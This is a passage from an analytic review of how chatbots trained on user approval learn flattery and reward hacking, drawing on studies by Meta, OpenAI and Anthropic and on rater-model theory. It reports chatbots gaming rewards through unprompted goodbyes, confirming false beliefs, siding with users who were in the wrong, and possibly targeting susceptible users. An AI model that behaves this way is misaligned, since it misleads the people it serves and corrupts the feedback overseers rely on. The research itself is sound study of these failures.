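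The team chose hearts over thumbs partly because hearts were more strongly associated with users coming back. When the share of replies a new user hearted on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs up. These are correlations, and someone who already likes the chatbot may both give hearts and return.

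The reward model learned from a million real examples, a tenth of which had a heart. It used up to ten turns of the conversation to estimate how likely the latest reply was to receive one. Given one reply with a heart and one without, it scored the first higher about 85% of the time. But it was poor at distinguishing true replies from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals, because users tend not to give them hearts.

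The model's scores predicted how users would react to a new version of the chatbot. Across ten earlier versions, none of them trained to earn hearts, the average score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in how often real users gave hearts.

The team then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight on hearts. All three also learned from a helpfulness reward model, based on comparisons by expert annotators, and a safety reward model. The team randomly assigned users to the three versions and counted hearts on about a million prompts for each.

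| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

Because hearts are rare, the 28% rise amounts to 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies. The 9.7% rise is less certain. It was barely significant ($p = 0.034$), and the test treated every prompt as independent, even though one person can send many prompts and some people give hearts more freely than others.

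Meta's team describes the losses in helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but percentages mean little on a scale whose zero point is arbitrary. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.25 points means that annotators would prefer the original version's answer about 56% of the time, and a gap of 0.07 means about 52%. By this estimate, experts found the version that users hearted most slightly less helpful than the original.

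### "Bye! Sending Love!"

The version trained with the most weight on hearts also began to end conversations for no reason, with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!". People often give a heart as they leave, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to receive one. The reward model therefore scored goodbyes higher, and the chatbot learned to say them more often. When one user typed gibberish several times, the chatbot said goodbye every time. Both versions trained on hearts also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the original.

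The farewells probably account for few of the extra hearts. Suppose unprompted goodbyes received hearts at the same rate as natural ones, 0.2% instead of 0.1%. Goodbyes became about 2 percentage points more common, so they would add about 2 of the 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies. Most of the rise must have had another cause, and the most likely one is tone. The replies became more cheerful and contained more exclamation marks, while their length hardly changed.

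It's debatable whether the cheerfulness counts as reward hacking. Users' ratings went up while the estimated helpfulness went down, but the chatbot still improved if a heart should measure how pleasant a reply is rather than how much it helped.

Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship, where they had already been most common. Meta's team sorted the conversations by purpose, not by type of user, so the results don't show whether lonely or dependent people received different replies than other users did.

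The team also doesn't report how many hearts different users gave. Since the reward model learned from individual replies, someone who gives hearts every day has more influence on the reward than someone who never does. If people who rely on the chatbot for company give more hearts, their preferences would be overrepresented in the reward.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving engaging chatbots through repeated releases, is more cautious about such signals. Its developers found that models predicting thumbs up or continued conversation were unsuitable as direct training rewards, for several reasons:

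- Users often skip the rating when the chatbot asks a clarifying question and rate the final answer instead, so the reward model favours long answers over questions.
- Thumbs up cluster at the end of conversations, which rewards farewells and flattery.
- The ratio of thumbs up to thumbs down differs between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. A reward model can therefore predict ratings by recognising the use, without judging the reply.
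- The reward model gives too much weight to whether the user already seemed satisfied earlier in the conversation.

The last two biases matter less when a system chooses between replies to the same message, because the replies share a history. Over a longer conversation, though, a chatbot could score higher by steering the conversation towards uses that people rate generously. The developers now use the predictions only as additional scores for ranking candidate replies.

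### How the GPT-4o update passed its tests

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 combined changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

This could happen even if users' ratings had only a modest weight. Suppose flattery lowers a reply's score on the main signal by 0.5 points and raises its user rating by 1 point. If the main signal has a weight of 0.8 and users' ratings have a weight of 0.2, flattery lowers the total reward by 0.2. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, flattery raises the total by 0.1, even though the users and the main signal are the same.

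OpenAI also saw cases in which the model's memory of a user made the flattery worse, though it has no evidence that memory does so broadly. The effect of memory would be worth measuring, because the simulated therapy chatbot learned to use notes about a user as its cue.

Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests, had experts try the model, and gave it to a small number of users. The automated test results were generally good, but none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. The users seemed to like the model. Some experts thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but they hadn't been asked to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in its tone and style.

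OpenAI launched the update because users responded positively, and later called this the wrong decision. Its user tests measured, among other things, the share of thumbs up, the same kind of signal that had been added to the training. A model that had learned to flatter people for thumbs up should do well on that measure, so the users' approval was not an independent check.

OpenAI completed the release on 25 April. Over the next two days, it watched how people used the model and concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the old version the next day. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

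OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its launch process and committed to blocking a release over such problems, even when user tests look good.

### Approval of conversations that may mislead

Anthropic's users can also give Claude a thumbs up or down. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used these ratings to examine whether people approve of conversations that may distort their judgement. They had Claude Opus 4.5 label three kinds of risk:

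- **Beliefs:** Claude confirms something false or unfounded, such as a user's theory that relatives are conspiring against them.
- **Value judgements:** the user leaves a moral verdict to Claude, such as whether a partner is "toxic".
- **Actions:** the user hands over a personal decision or task, for example by having Claude write a message to an ex-partner and sending it unchanged.

The labels usually describe a risk rather than a harm, because a transcript seldom shows what someone truly values or does next. Severe risks were rare in the 1.5 million conversations Anthropic studied from one week in December 2025. About 1 in 1,300 conversations carried a severe risk to the user's beliefs, 1 in 2,100 to their value judgements, and 1 in 6,000 to their actions. Moderate or severe risks were concentrated in personal subjects, appearing in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle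 but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

The ratings came from a separate sample of 563,612 conversations between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8% of these had a thumbs up. The table compares the risky conversations with that baseline.

| What was at risk | Moderate or severe risk | Signs that the harm had occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Above baseline | Above baseline |
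| Value judgements | Above baseline | Well below baseline |
| Actions | Above baseline | Well below baseline |

The low ratings in the last column resemble those of the shoppers who marked their chatbot down after learning what they had bought, but these ratings come from different people and different conversations. Part of the pattern also comes from how the conversations were labeled. One sign of harm to a person's actions was regret, such as a user saying that a message Claude had drafted "wasn't me", and people who express regret are more likely to give a thumbs down.

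Something similar may have raised the ratings for distorted beliefs, because the signs that a user had adopted a false belief included remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which also suggest satisfaction. The figures therefore show only that users often approve of conversations in which they seem to have come to believe something false, not how harm in general affects ratings.

Sharma and colleagues point out that a rating covers the whole conversation, and that nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful reply. Users also choose which conversations to rate, and may be more likely to rate those that went especially well or badly.

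Timing may explain part of the difference from the baseline. The monthly share of thumbs up rose from 75.7% at the start of the period to 83.6% at the end, while risky conversations became more common, so they would tend to come from months with better ratings overall. This effect can't be very large, since the best month had 83.7% thumbs up, only about four points above the average. Conversation subject is a less likely explanation, because Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern across all subjects.

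In most of the risky conversations, users asked Claude to confirm a suspicion, judge a partner or write a message, and rarely objected when it did. They resemble the simulated gambler who wanted encouragement from the start. But in the conversations that put beliefs at risk, the problem usually grew. A user would propose a theory, Claude would confirm it, and the user would build a larger theory on that confirmation, so Claude helped create the beliefs it later confirmed.

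### A preference model that barely took sides

Users' approval affects a model's training only if the reward reflects it. Sharma and colleagues therefore tested a reward model, also called a preference model, that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers.

The researchers generated 3,600 artificial conversations and kept the 360 that were most likely to draw out a distorting reply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each, and Claude Opus 4.5 labelled which of them supported the distortion. The preference model then picked the best reply from increasingly large sets. The share of distorting replies among its picks changed little as the sets grew. It should have risen if the model tended to score those replies higher than others, and fallen if it scored them lower.

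The preference model did sometimes score the more controlling reply higher. In one example, a parent asked what to do about a three-year-old having a tantrum because the television was off. Two replies advised the parent to stick to the limit. The one that gave firm instructions scored 1.25, while the one that added that the parent knew the child best scored 0.56.

That example also shows how fine the distinctions were. The two replies recommend nearly the same thing, and it's debatable whether the first distorts anyone's judgement. Sharma and colleagues found that the labels were noisy and sometimes depended on whether a reply included a phrase such as "you know best". Such noise would hide a weak preference in either direction.

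Picking the best of 32 replies is also a milder test than training. Repeated training can make a model produce replies it would hardly ever have written before, as happened with the simulated therapy users. The users seemed to prefer distorting replies. The result suggests that this reward model didn't strongly favor such replies, but it also did little to discourage them.

### Flattery tested at random

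Claude's users decided what to ask and whether to rate the answer, but experiments can separate the effect of a flattering reply from the effect of the person who receives it. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 widely used models approved of things people had done or planned to do. On average, the models approved 49% more often than humans did.

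One test used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Readers had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. Another test used descriptions of harmful acts, such as forging a former supervisor's signature. Of the replies that clearly took a side, 47% approved of the act. The models included GPT-4o and others from its generation. Anthropic reports that its own models have become less sycophantic over time.

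Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. They had registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

In the first two experiments, people imagined being the person in the wrong in one of four disputes from the forum, then read a reply that sided either with them or with the forum's verdict. One experiment also varied whether the reply's style was warm or neutral, and the other varied whether people were told that the reply came from a human or an AI. In the third, people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a flattering or a critical model over eight turns.

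The table shows how much the flattering reply changed people's answers on seven-point scales, compared with the critical one.

| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict | Rating of quality | Willingness to use it again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, style varied | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined dispute, source varied | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
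| Own conflict, live chat | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

Willingness to repair meant being ready to apologise, take the initiative or change one's behaviour. In letters to the other person in the dispute, 75% of people who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery. Flattering replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may help to explain the effect.

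This evidence about ratings is more direct than the shopping study's. Cheng and colleagues randomly assigned different advice to people in the same situation and compared their immediate ratings. People preferred the reply that contradicted the forum's verdict. The live chat had no such verdict to compare with, and some participants may have been right about their conflict and deserved the reassurance.

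The effect on a single rating was modest. In the live chat, the published confidence interval implies that ratings varied by about 1.4 points from person to person. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random user of the flattering model would give a higher rating than a random user of the critical model about 59% of the time. If users chose the flattering answer over the critical one at that same rate, the Bradley–Terry formula would score flattery nearly 0.4 higher. This estimate is rough because nobody in the experiment compared the two models directly. Still, training on thousands of ratings can exploit even a small average advantage.

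The size of the advantage also depends on the comparison. The critical model always disapproved of what the person had done, so the difference in ratings may reflect a dislike of criticism as well as a liking for flattery. Cheng and colleagues didn't include a neutral condition, because people often read neutral replies as approval. This meant they couldn't test whether people would rate flattery any higher than a tactful reply that raised the other person's side without passing judgement. If people rated the two equally, a developer could discourage flattery without losing users' approval.

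The experiment that varied the source shows that ratings are a poor measure of influence. People rated the same reply 0.64 points lower for quality, and trusted it less, when they thought an AI had written it. But flattery changed their view of the dispute about as much whether or not they thought so. A company that saw low ratings for its AI advice could wrongly conclude that the advice had little effect.

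### Evidence about susceptible users

No published study seems to show a deployed chatbot learning from real ratings to single out susceptible users, as the simulated therapy chatbot did. A convincing test would compare a model before and after training on users' reactions, and check whether it had begun to answer susceptible users differently from other people who made similar requests.

Meta's team had suitable versions of the chatbot but compared uses rather than users. OpenAI could compare the withdrawn update with the version it replaced, but its account describes the model's behaviour in general. Sharma and colleagues did look at the state of individual users, and found that conversations were more likely to carry a moderate or severe risk when the user seemed vulnerable, was attached to Claude or depended on it.

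This could indicate targeting, but it has simpler explanations. People in a crisis may ask for more confirmation or want someone else to decide for them. The labels for value judgements and actions also depend partly on what the user does, so a user who hands over many decisions raises the measured risk even if Claude treats everyone alike. Sharma and colleagues analysed each conversation separately and didn't compare Claude before and after training on ratings.

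The results from Cheng and colleagues suggest that ordinary flattery may work without being aimed at particular users. They tested whether traits such as personality, demographics and attitudes to AI changed how much people preferred the flattering system, and found no significant differences. Such tests can miss moderate differences, but if flattery works on people in general, there is little reason for a chatbot to single out those who enjoy it most.

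The effect of flattery on people's judgement did depend somewhat on their traits. In one experiment, flattery made people with positive attitudes to AI feel more strongly that they were in the right. In another, it had a greater effect on people who saw the adviser as objective. These differences didn't significantly affect the ratings, so a model trained on ratings wouldn't necessarily learn to exploit them.

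Targeting is more plausible for replies that most people would dislike, such as encouragement to stop taking their medication. As in the simulation, such replies could be too rare to show up in an average over all users.

Outside researchers have had little access to data on how people use AI models. Anthropic acknowledges that they must rely either on AI companies' published analyses, which often address the companies' own questions, or on public datasets that overrepresent casual use. In a pilot programme, Anthropic let three research institutions design their own studies of Claude usage data, using the same privacy-preserving tool as its staff.

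## Which rater model the measurements support

Raters may be accurate apart from noise, limited in what they can see, or open to persuasion. These possibilities predict undeserved approval for different answers, so the experiments can provide evidence for or against each.

| Study | Who rated | What moved them | Was the truth known? | What it means for rater models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Readers and student programmers with a few minutes per item | How a wrong output was written | Yes | Favours a persuadable rater; counts against pure noise |
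| Liu and colleagues | Quiz takers paid for right answers | A partner's arguments | Yes | Favours a persuadable rater; counts against fixed susceptibility, since resistance grew |
| Recchia and colleagues | Freelancers with time and internet access | An answer from a system they knew was usually right | Yes | Favours deference; counts against haste as the whole explanation |
| Liang and colleagues | Online shoppers | Learning what they had bought | Yes, after the first rating | Favours a rater with a limited view; counts against accurate foresight |
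| Hatgis-Kessell | Raters of a driving game | A score on the screen, training or new wording | Yes | Favours modelling the person and interface together; counts against one fixed rule |
| Cheng and colleagues | People with a real or imagined conflict | Being told they were right | Partly | Favours a widely shared liking for approval |
| Akbulut and colleagues | People giving their views in three countries | A chatbot with a covert goal | Mostly not | Favours a persuadable rater; leaves differences between people unknown |
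| Williams and colleagues | Simulated users | Encouragement that a few users wanted | Partly; a model judged harm | Assumes a mixture of rater types; can't confirm one in people |
| Meta's team | Chatbot users giving hearts | Probably a more cheerful tone | No | Fits both a taste for warmth and undue influence |

Studies with no known correct answer are weaker evidence, because people may have had good reasons to approve of an answer. In studies where the experimenters knew the correct answer, noise alone explains little of the results, but several other explanations remain.

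### What a convincing error is worth

A system can raise its approval rate by being right more often or by making its errors more acceptable. Let $c$ be the share of answers that are correct, $t$ the share of correct answers that raters accept, and $f$ the false positive rate. The approval rate is

$$A = ct + (1-c)f.$$

Raising $f$ increases approval at the rate $1-c$, the share of wrong answers. Raising $c$ increases it at the rate $t-f$, because correcting an answer changes its chance of acceptance from $f$ to $t$.

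Under the general reward in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, $f$ rose from 0.467 to 0.702. With half the answers correct, that rise adds $0.5 \times 0.235$, or about 12 percentage points, to the approval rate. If $f$ had stayed at 0.467 and $t$ were 0.75, an illustrative value, the model would have needed to raise its accuracy from 50% to about 92% to gain as much approval. Based on the published error rate, $t$ was probably nearer 0.65, and then even perfect accuracy would have added only about 9 points.

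Accuracy raises approval so little here because the readers weren't good at telling right answers from wrong ones. Convincing errors shrink the gain further. Once $f$ is 0.702, ten more points of correctness add only half a point of approval, assuming $t$ is still 0.75. Convincing errors raise approval most on tasks where the system often fails. If 90% of its answers are correct, the same rise in $f$ adds only 2.4 points.

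The 12-point estimate is too high for the experiment as a whole, because the study's $f$ comes only from questions that both models got wrong. Approval actually rose by 9.4 points. The published totals for all questions can show where that rise came from. The change in the share of outputs that were both right and accepted is half of the change in approval, minus the change in the error rate, plus the change in correctness:

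$$\tfrac{1}{2}(9.4 - 7.4 - 1.8) = 0.1 \text{ points}.$$

So if the three totals describe the same questions, almost all the gain came from wrong answers. If $f$ started from the same level across all wrong answers, it would have risen by about 17 points instead of 23.5.

In the re-run by Chandna and colleagues, the original model's accuracy stayed close to 50% throughout, so setting $c$ at 0.5 is reasonable. At the old $f$ and a $t$ of 0.75, the 23-point gain in accuracy from their corrected training would raise approval by about 6.5 points, roughly half as much as a similar rise in $f$ would. The calculation shows how much approval a model can gain from convincing errors, but not how readily it learns to make them in ordinary training.

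### Errors that follow an answer's style

Random errors do little harm when there are enough ratings. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that training on unlimited comparisons ranks answers by their average value if the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every answer, and a mild further condition holds. A persuadable rater breaks the assumption about noise, because the error depends on how the answer is written.

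A rater whose judgments depended only on correctness and noise should have accepted the two models' answers equally often on the questions both models got wrong. With about a hundred questions, chance would typically produce a gap of around 7 points, but the observed gap was 23.5 points. Extra noise can't explain a false positive rate of 70% either, since guessing between two options would produce a rate of 50%.

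Errors are also correlated across different judges. In the small pilot by Kirchner and colleagues, the wrong solutions that were harder for AI verifiers to detect were also harder for people to detect. We would not expect this if each judge's errors were independent noise.

The Bradley–Terry formula can fit the readers' verdicts by giving convincing wrong answers higher scores, so a developer who checked only how well a model fits people's choices could miss the problem.

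Inconsistent ratings can also lean in one direction. Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistent raters gave more lenient harm ratings. The typical rater in that dataset gave conflicting scores on 37% of similar pairs, close to the 36% for all pairs, so a few careless raters don't account for the inconsistency. However, some of those pairs differed in meaning as well as wording, so part of the apparent inconsistency was justified.

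### A minority hidden in the average

Suppose raters compare a plain answer, a flattering one and a gushing one. Nine in ten dislike flattery and score the answers 0, −2 and −4. The rest score them 0, 2 and 4. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, raters as a group prefer the flattering answer to the plain one 19.5% of the time, and the gushing answer to the flattering one equally often.

A single rater who fitted those two comparisons would prefer the gushing answer to the plain one 5.6% of the time, but the mixed group does so 11.4% of the time because the minority almost always chooses it. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove more generally that one Bradley–Terry rater can't represent a mixture of such raters.

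Averaging can also favour an answer that nobody likes much. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, three equally large groups value summaries as follows:

| Summary | Group A | Group B | Group C | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average value, but it wins 50.3% of its comparisons with each of the other two, so standard preference training ranks it first. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that such training ranks answers by Borda count, or how often each one beats the alternatives. Strong preferences count for less in this ranking than they would in an average of values.

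This can be good or bad. In one of their examples, a college-admissions chatbot learns to leave out information about a grant for low-income students because most of its users are well off and prefer other content. The same rule also limits the influence of a small group that strongly likes harmful encouragement, but only if the system gives everyone the same answer.

A mixture model keeps the groups separate. If a share $\pi_k$ of raters belongs to type $k$, the chance that a random rater approves of answer $a$ is

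$$P(a) = \sum_k \pi_k P_k(a).$$

The system's approval rate depends only on this sum when it knows nothing about the rater. If users' messages reveal their type, the system can choose the best-rated answer for each $P_k$, as the simulated therapy chatbot learned to do.

A model of an average rater may therefore be good enough to predict what a system learns from anonymous paid evaluators, as long as the model includes persuasion. To predict what a system learns from ordinary users, developers need to model the different types of rater and the cues that reveal them. No study in the table has estimated these types from real people's ratings.

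### Separating a lasting minority from noise

The 11.4% preference for the gushing answer could also come from identical raters who each choose it at random 11.4% of the time. Researchers can tell the two cases apart by asking the same people twice, but not from anonymous ratings of that pair.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, give a formula for this. Code each choice as +1 or −1, and let $\tau$ be the variance between people's average choices. If $D_{\text{different}}$ is how often two people disagree and $D_{\text{same}}$ is how often one person gives two different answers, then

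$$D_{\text{different}} - D_{\text{same}} = \frac{\tau}{2}.$$

In both versions of the example, two randomly chosen people disagree about 20% of the time. If there is a lasting minority, one person asked twice gives different answers only 3.5% of the time. If everyone is alike and choosing at random, that figure is also about 20%. The method assumes that the two answers are independent given the person's type, so if raters remember and repeat their first answer, noise will look like lasting disagreement.

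Some raters may have no preference and choose only because the form requires it. An even split between two answers could come entirely from such people, from noisy but identical raters, or from two firmly opposed groups. Saravanan and colleagues show that letting raters abstain reveals how many have no preference. They tested their methods only on synthetic data. Each question had 512 anonymous ratings, plus up to 64 repeat pairs and 64 ratings with an abstain option. Collecting this much data for every prompt would be expensive, but a developer could do it for a sample.

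Many datasets don't even record which ratings came from the same person. *MixDPO*, a 2026 paper on varied preferences, notes that Anthropic's widely used helpfulness and harmlessness data came from about 115 raters but doesn't show who made each choice. Shirali and colleagues show that anonymous comparisons can't identify the average value across rater types, but even knowing which pairs of comparisons came from the same person allows an approximate correction.

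Knowing who gave each rating isn't always enough to tell inattention from a difference in preferences. *Users as Annotators* (2025) fits a mixture of more and less attentive users to their ratings, and its main method assumes that all users share the same underlying preference rate. If that rate can vary freely from user to user, the data generally aren't enough to separate the two.

### Four explanations for one rating

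Suppose a chatbot recommends an expensive investment fund and the user gives it a thumbs up. The same rating could have any of four causes. The chatbot's argument may have given the user a false belief about the fund's returns, or it may have changed the user's values, for example by making them care less about risk. The user may also have been in a hurry, or may have deferred to the chatbot because it is usually right.

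More ratings of the same kind won't necessarily help. Let $\beta$ be how reliably a rater's choices follow their values. The Bradley–Terry formula then becomes

$$P(a \text{ over } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(r_a - r_b)}}.$$

Reversing the signs of both $\beta$ and the values leaves every probability unchanged, so someone who values $a$ and usually chooses well looks exactly like someone who values $b$ and usually chooses badly. Lang and colleagues cite a more general 2018 result by Mindermann and Armstrong, that a system can't learn both a person's values and their way of choosing without further assumptions.

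Additional measurements can supply some of the missing information:

| Possible explanations | Measurement that would separate them |
|---|---|
| Changed belief or changed values | Reveal the facts and ask for a second rating. Correcting a belief removes its effect, but a change in values remains. |
| Changed belief or haste | Give randomly chosen raters more time but no new evidence. The effect of haste should shrink more. |
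| Changed belief or deference | Show the argument without its source, and the verdict without the argument. |
| Changed values or haste | Ask about new cases with the same trade-off later, without a deadline. Changed values should carry over. |
| Changed values or deference | Ask about similar cases before any AI has given a view on them. |
| Haste or deference | Vary the time limit and the system's known accuracy independently. |

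Each study covers only part of this list. For example, the shoppers' second ratings could show a changed belief but not changed values. The readers all had the same deadline, so we can't separate the effects of haste and persuasion on their verdicts.

A test for haste that gives people extra time has to keep the evidence fixed, because they could otherwise use that time to look for evidence, which may correct their beliefs. An easier test might vary the number of options. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) shows that, within its theoretical model, a person's choices from sets of two and three options together identify their underlying preference. None of the studies above tried this on people rating chatbots.

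Lang and colleagues mention collecting a few expensive ratings from people who can see everything the system did, alongside many cheap ratings from people who can't. They also suggest letting raters ask the system what it did, but the ratings would then depend on whether it answered honestly.

### From a wrong rater model to a wrong reward

No rater model will be exactly right, so developers need to know how much damage its errors do. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* for systems that learn from demonstrations. Such a system watches a person perform a task and infers the reward they are pursuing by choosing the one that makes their actions most likely under its model of the person.

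Their pessimistic result is that a tiny error in that model can make the inferred reward very wrong. For tasks with continuous actions, they show that any set of demonstrations could have come from a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. The proof relies on a very unusual person. In the example, this person strongly overvalues a tiny range of actions around the recorded one, but only if the person's true reward is near one extreme.

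The optimistic result rules out such cases by assuming that behaviour is "strongly log-concave" in the reward. Roughly, if increasing a reward makes an action less likely, increasing it further can't make the action more likely again. Let $\theta^*$ be the true reward parameters, $\tilde\theta$ the inferred ones, and $D$ the average difference between the model's predicted action probabilities and the person's real ones, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. Then

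$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\tilde\theta - \theta^*\rVert^2\right] \le \frac{2D}{\kappa},$$

where $\kappa$ is larger when the actions pin down the reward more sharply. Since the bound applies to the squared error, halving $D$ lowers the limit on the error itself by only about 29%.

Hong and colleagues tested this with simulated people who were short-sighted, misjudged how the world worked or were still learning. They also recorded ten real people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The players often crashed because they misjudged gravity. The error in the inferred reward fell as the researchers moved the assumed model from near-perfect play towards the players' real behaviour.

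This is encouraging, but it doesn't carry over directly to ratings. The unknown reward in the landing game was a single number, the position of the landing pad. The analysis also assumes that the data would identify the reward if the model of the person were right, but ratings often don't identify it even then.

A susceptible minority can break the log-concavity assumption too. Suppose a tenth of raters always approve of flattery, while the rest approve less as their dislike of it grows. Total approval then levels off at 10% instead of falling towards zero, so its logarithm isn't concave. The reassuring bound therefore doesn't cover one of the cases that matter most for targeting.

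Larger errors in the model of a person can do more harm than the person's biases. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares inference that uses the right model of a biased person with inference that treats everyone as noisily rational. The harm from using the wrong model was much greater than the differences caused by the biases. In one example, a short-sighted person goes to a nearby reward because they can't see a better one further away. A system that assumes they can see both concludes that the distant reward isn't much better.

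### The best-fitting model or a cautious one

These results support choosing the model that best predicts people's choices. More accurate models of people tend to give better rewards, and a developer can compare models on choices held back from training. A model that overestimates how easily people are swayed can also make rewards worse. If it treats confident wording as always misleading, it will penalise confident answers that are right.

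A rater model that fits past ratings well may stop fitting during training, because training searches for high-scoring answers, and these can be unlike anything the raters judged. In the mathematics experiment, the weak AI judge became less reliable as the model trained against it. Mathematical guarantees don't remove this risk. For instance, the proof by Knox and colleagues that regret-based choices reveal the best behaviour assumes that raters choose by regret.

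Models that fit equally well can also fail in different ways. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) considers a customer who buys a product in flashy packaging because they couldn't properly evaluate a cheaper one. A system that assumes the customer compared both products will learn that the customer values flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, a system can learn the opposite of what the person wants. The paper finds some kinds of error less harmful than others, so designers may be able to deliberately err towards the safer ones.

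How cautious a developer should be depends on the size of the possible harm as well as on how well each rater model fits the evidence. Suppose the evidence gives an 80% chance that raters are accurate and a 20% chance that they are easily persuaded. A more confident style gains 1 point if raters are accurate and loses 6 if they are easily persuaded. Its expected value is −0.4, but a developer who uses only the likelier model will adopt it. If the possible loss were only 2 points, the expected value would be +0.4, and a developer who planned for the worst case would reject a worthwhile change.

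Siththaranjan and colleagues tested one form of caution on the Anthropic data, which combine comparisons for helpfulness with comparisons for harmlessness. Their reward model estimates a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. They gave it pairs of responses to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into answering harmfully. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful response higher 25.1% of the time. One version of the new model did so 32.1% of the time when responses were ranked by average score, but only 13.4% when they were ranked by the low end of the range. That version picked the more helpful answer 66.2% of the time, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

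The improvement therefore came from using the range cautiously, since estimating it didn't help by itself. Caution works when raters disagree, or when they follow different instructions, as they did here. But if nearly everyone falls for the same convincing error, the range will be narrow and even its low end will be too high. To allow for that, a cautious model needs an estimate of the errors raters share, which developers can get by including some questions whose answers they already know.

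## What these experiments can and cannot show about incentives

A rater model describes how people respond to a system's outputs, while a causal influence diagram supports a prediction about the system itself. The prediction is that if the system's outputs affect a rater and the rater's response affects the system's reward, then for some probabilities and reward values, the policies that earn the most reward would gain by influencing the rater. Most of the many experiments that appear to test this prediction examine only part of it.

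### Path, payoff and search

The step from a diagram to an incentive is a theorem, so no experiment could refute it. An experiment could show that a real system doesn't fit the diagram, or that training doesn't lead the system to act on the incentive. Anyone who predicts that a model will learn to mislead its raters is therefore assuming three things:

- a path: during training, the model's answers affect what a person believes, and the belief affects the reward;
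- a payoff: some misleading answer earns more than the best honest one;
- a successful search: training finds that misleading answer.

The graph settles only whether a path exists, so the payoff has to come from measurements.

A diagram of a system's incentives does not show whether training will find a way to pursue them. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) lists limited data, too little training, low capacity and local optima as reasons a system might not pursue an incentive it has. A model can also manipulate people without being rewarded for it, for example because it learned to imitate manipulative text from the internet.

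### Live raters and frozen reward models

If people rate the answers while the model trains, the rating is the reward and the graph is

answer → person's belief → rating.

With a frozen reward model, people gave their ratings before this round of training began, and the graph is

earlier ratings → reward model → score ← answer.

An answer may still change the beliefs of whoever reads it later, but those beliefs do not affect the score. The model therefore has no instrumental control incentive on anyone's beliefs.

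A model can still learn to mislead people under this arrangement, as a side effect of exploiting the reward model. If confident wording swayed the original raters, the reward model will score it highly, and wording that exploits the reward model may also mislead people.

Nobody rated answers during training in the study by Wen and colleagues, so it couldn't have shown whether a model learns to influence live raters, even if its code had worked correctly. Meta's experiment with hearts also used a model trained on users' past reactions.

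Whether a system is trained against a reward model or live raters affects how far it can mislead people. A reward model has flaws that people don't share, so a system that keeps exploiting them may end up with answers that score well but convince nobody. Live raters would stop rewarding such answers, so training against them would keep favouring answers that still convince people, though people may also become harder to fool, as the quiz takers did.

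Freezing the reward model also preserves some of raters' past mistakes. *Agent Incentives* points out that rewarding a news feed for predicted clicks works only if the predictions leave out the effect of earlier posts. A reward model trained on ratings can't easily meet a similar condition, because each answer had already influenced the rater before the rater scored it. If the answer misled the rater, the inflated rating became training data. Freezing the model removes the reward for changing people further but keeps the reward for whatever misled them before.

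The path can reopen when developers collect new ratings for the next round. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) demonstrated this in *Alignment Tampering* with a model they had deliberately trained to mention "AI" in its better answers and omit it from its worse ones. GPT-4.1 ranked the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness. In 41% of the resulting pairs, the preferred answer mentioned AI and the rejected one didn't, while the reverse happened in only 0.1%. The pattern was similar with human raters, at 36% and 1.3%.

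A reward model trained on the rankings favoured answers that mentioned AI, even over otherwise similar ones. Further training against the reward model raised the share of answers containing the word "AI" from 19% to nearly 100%. The raters had judged quality sensibly, but their rankings didn't include their reasons.

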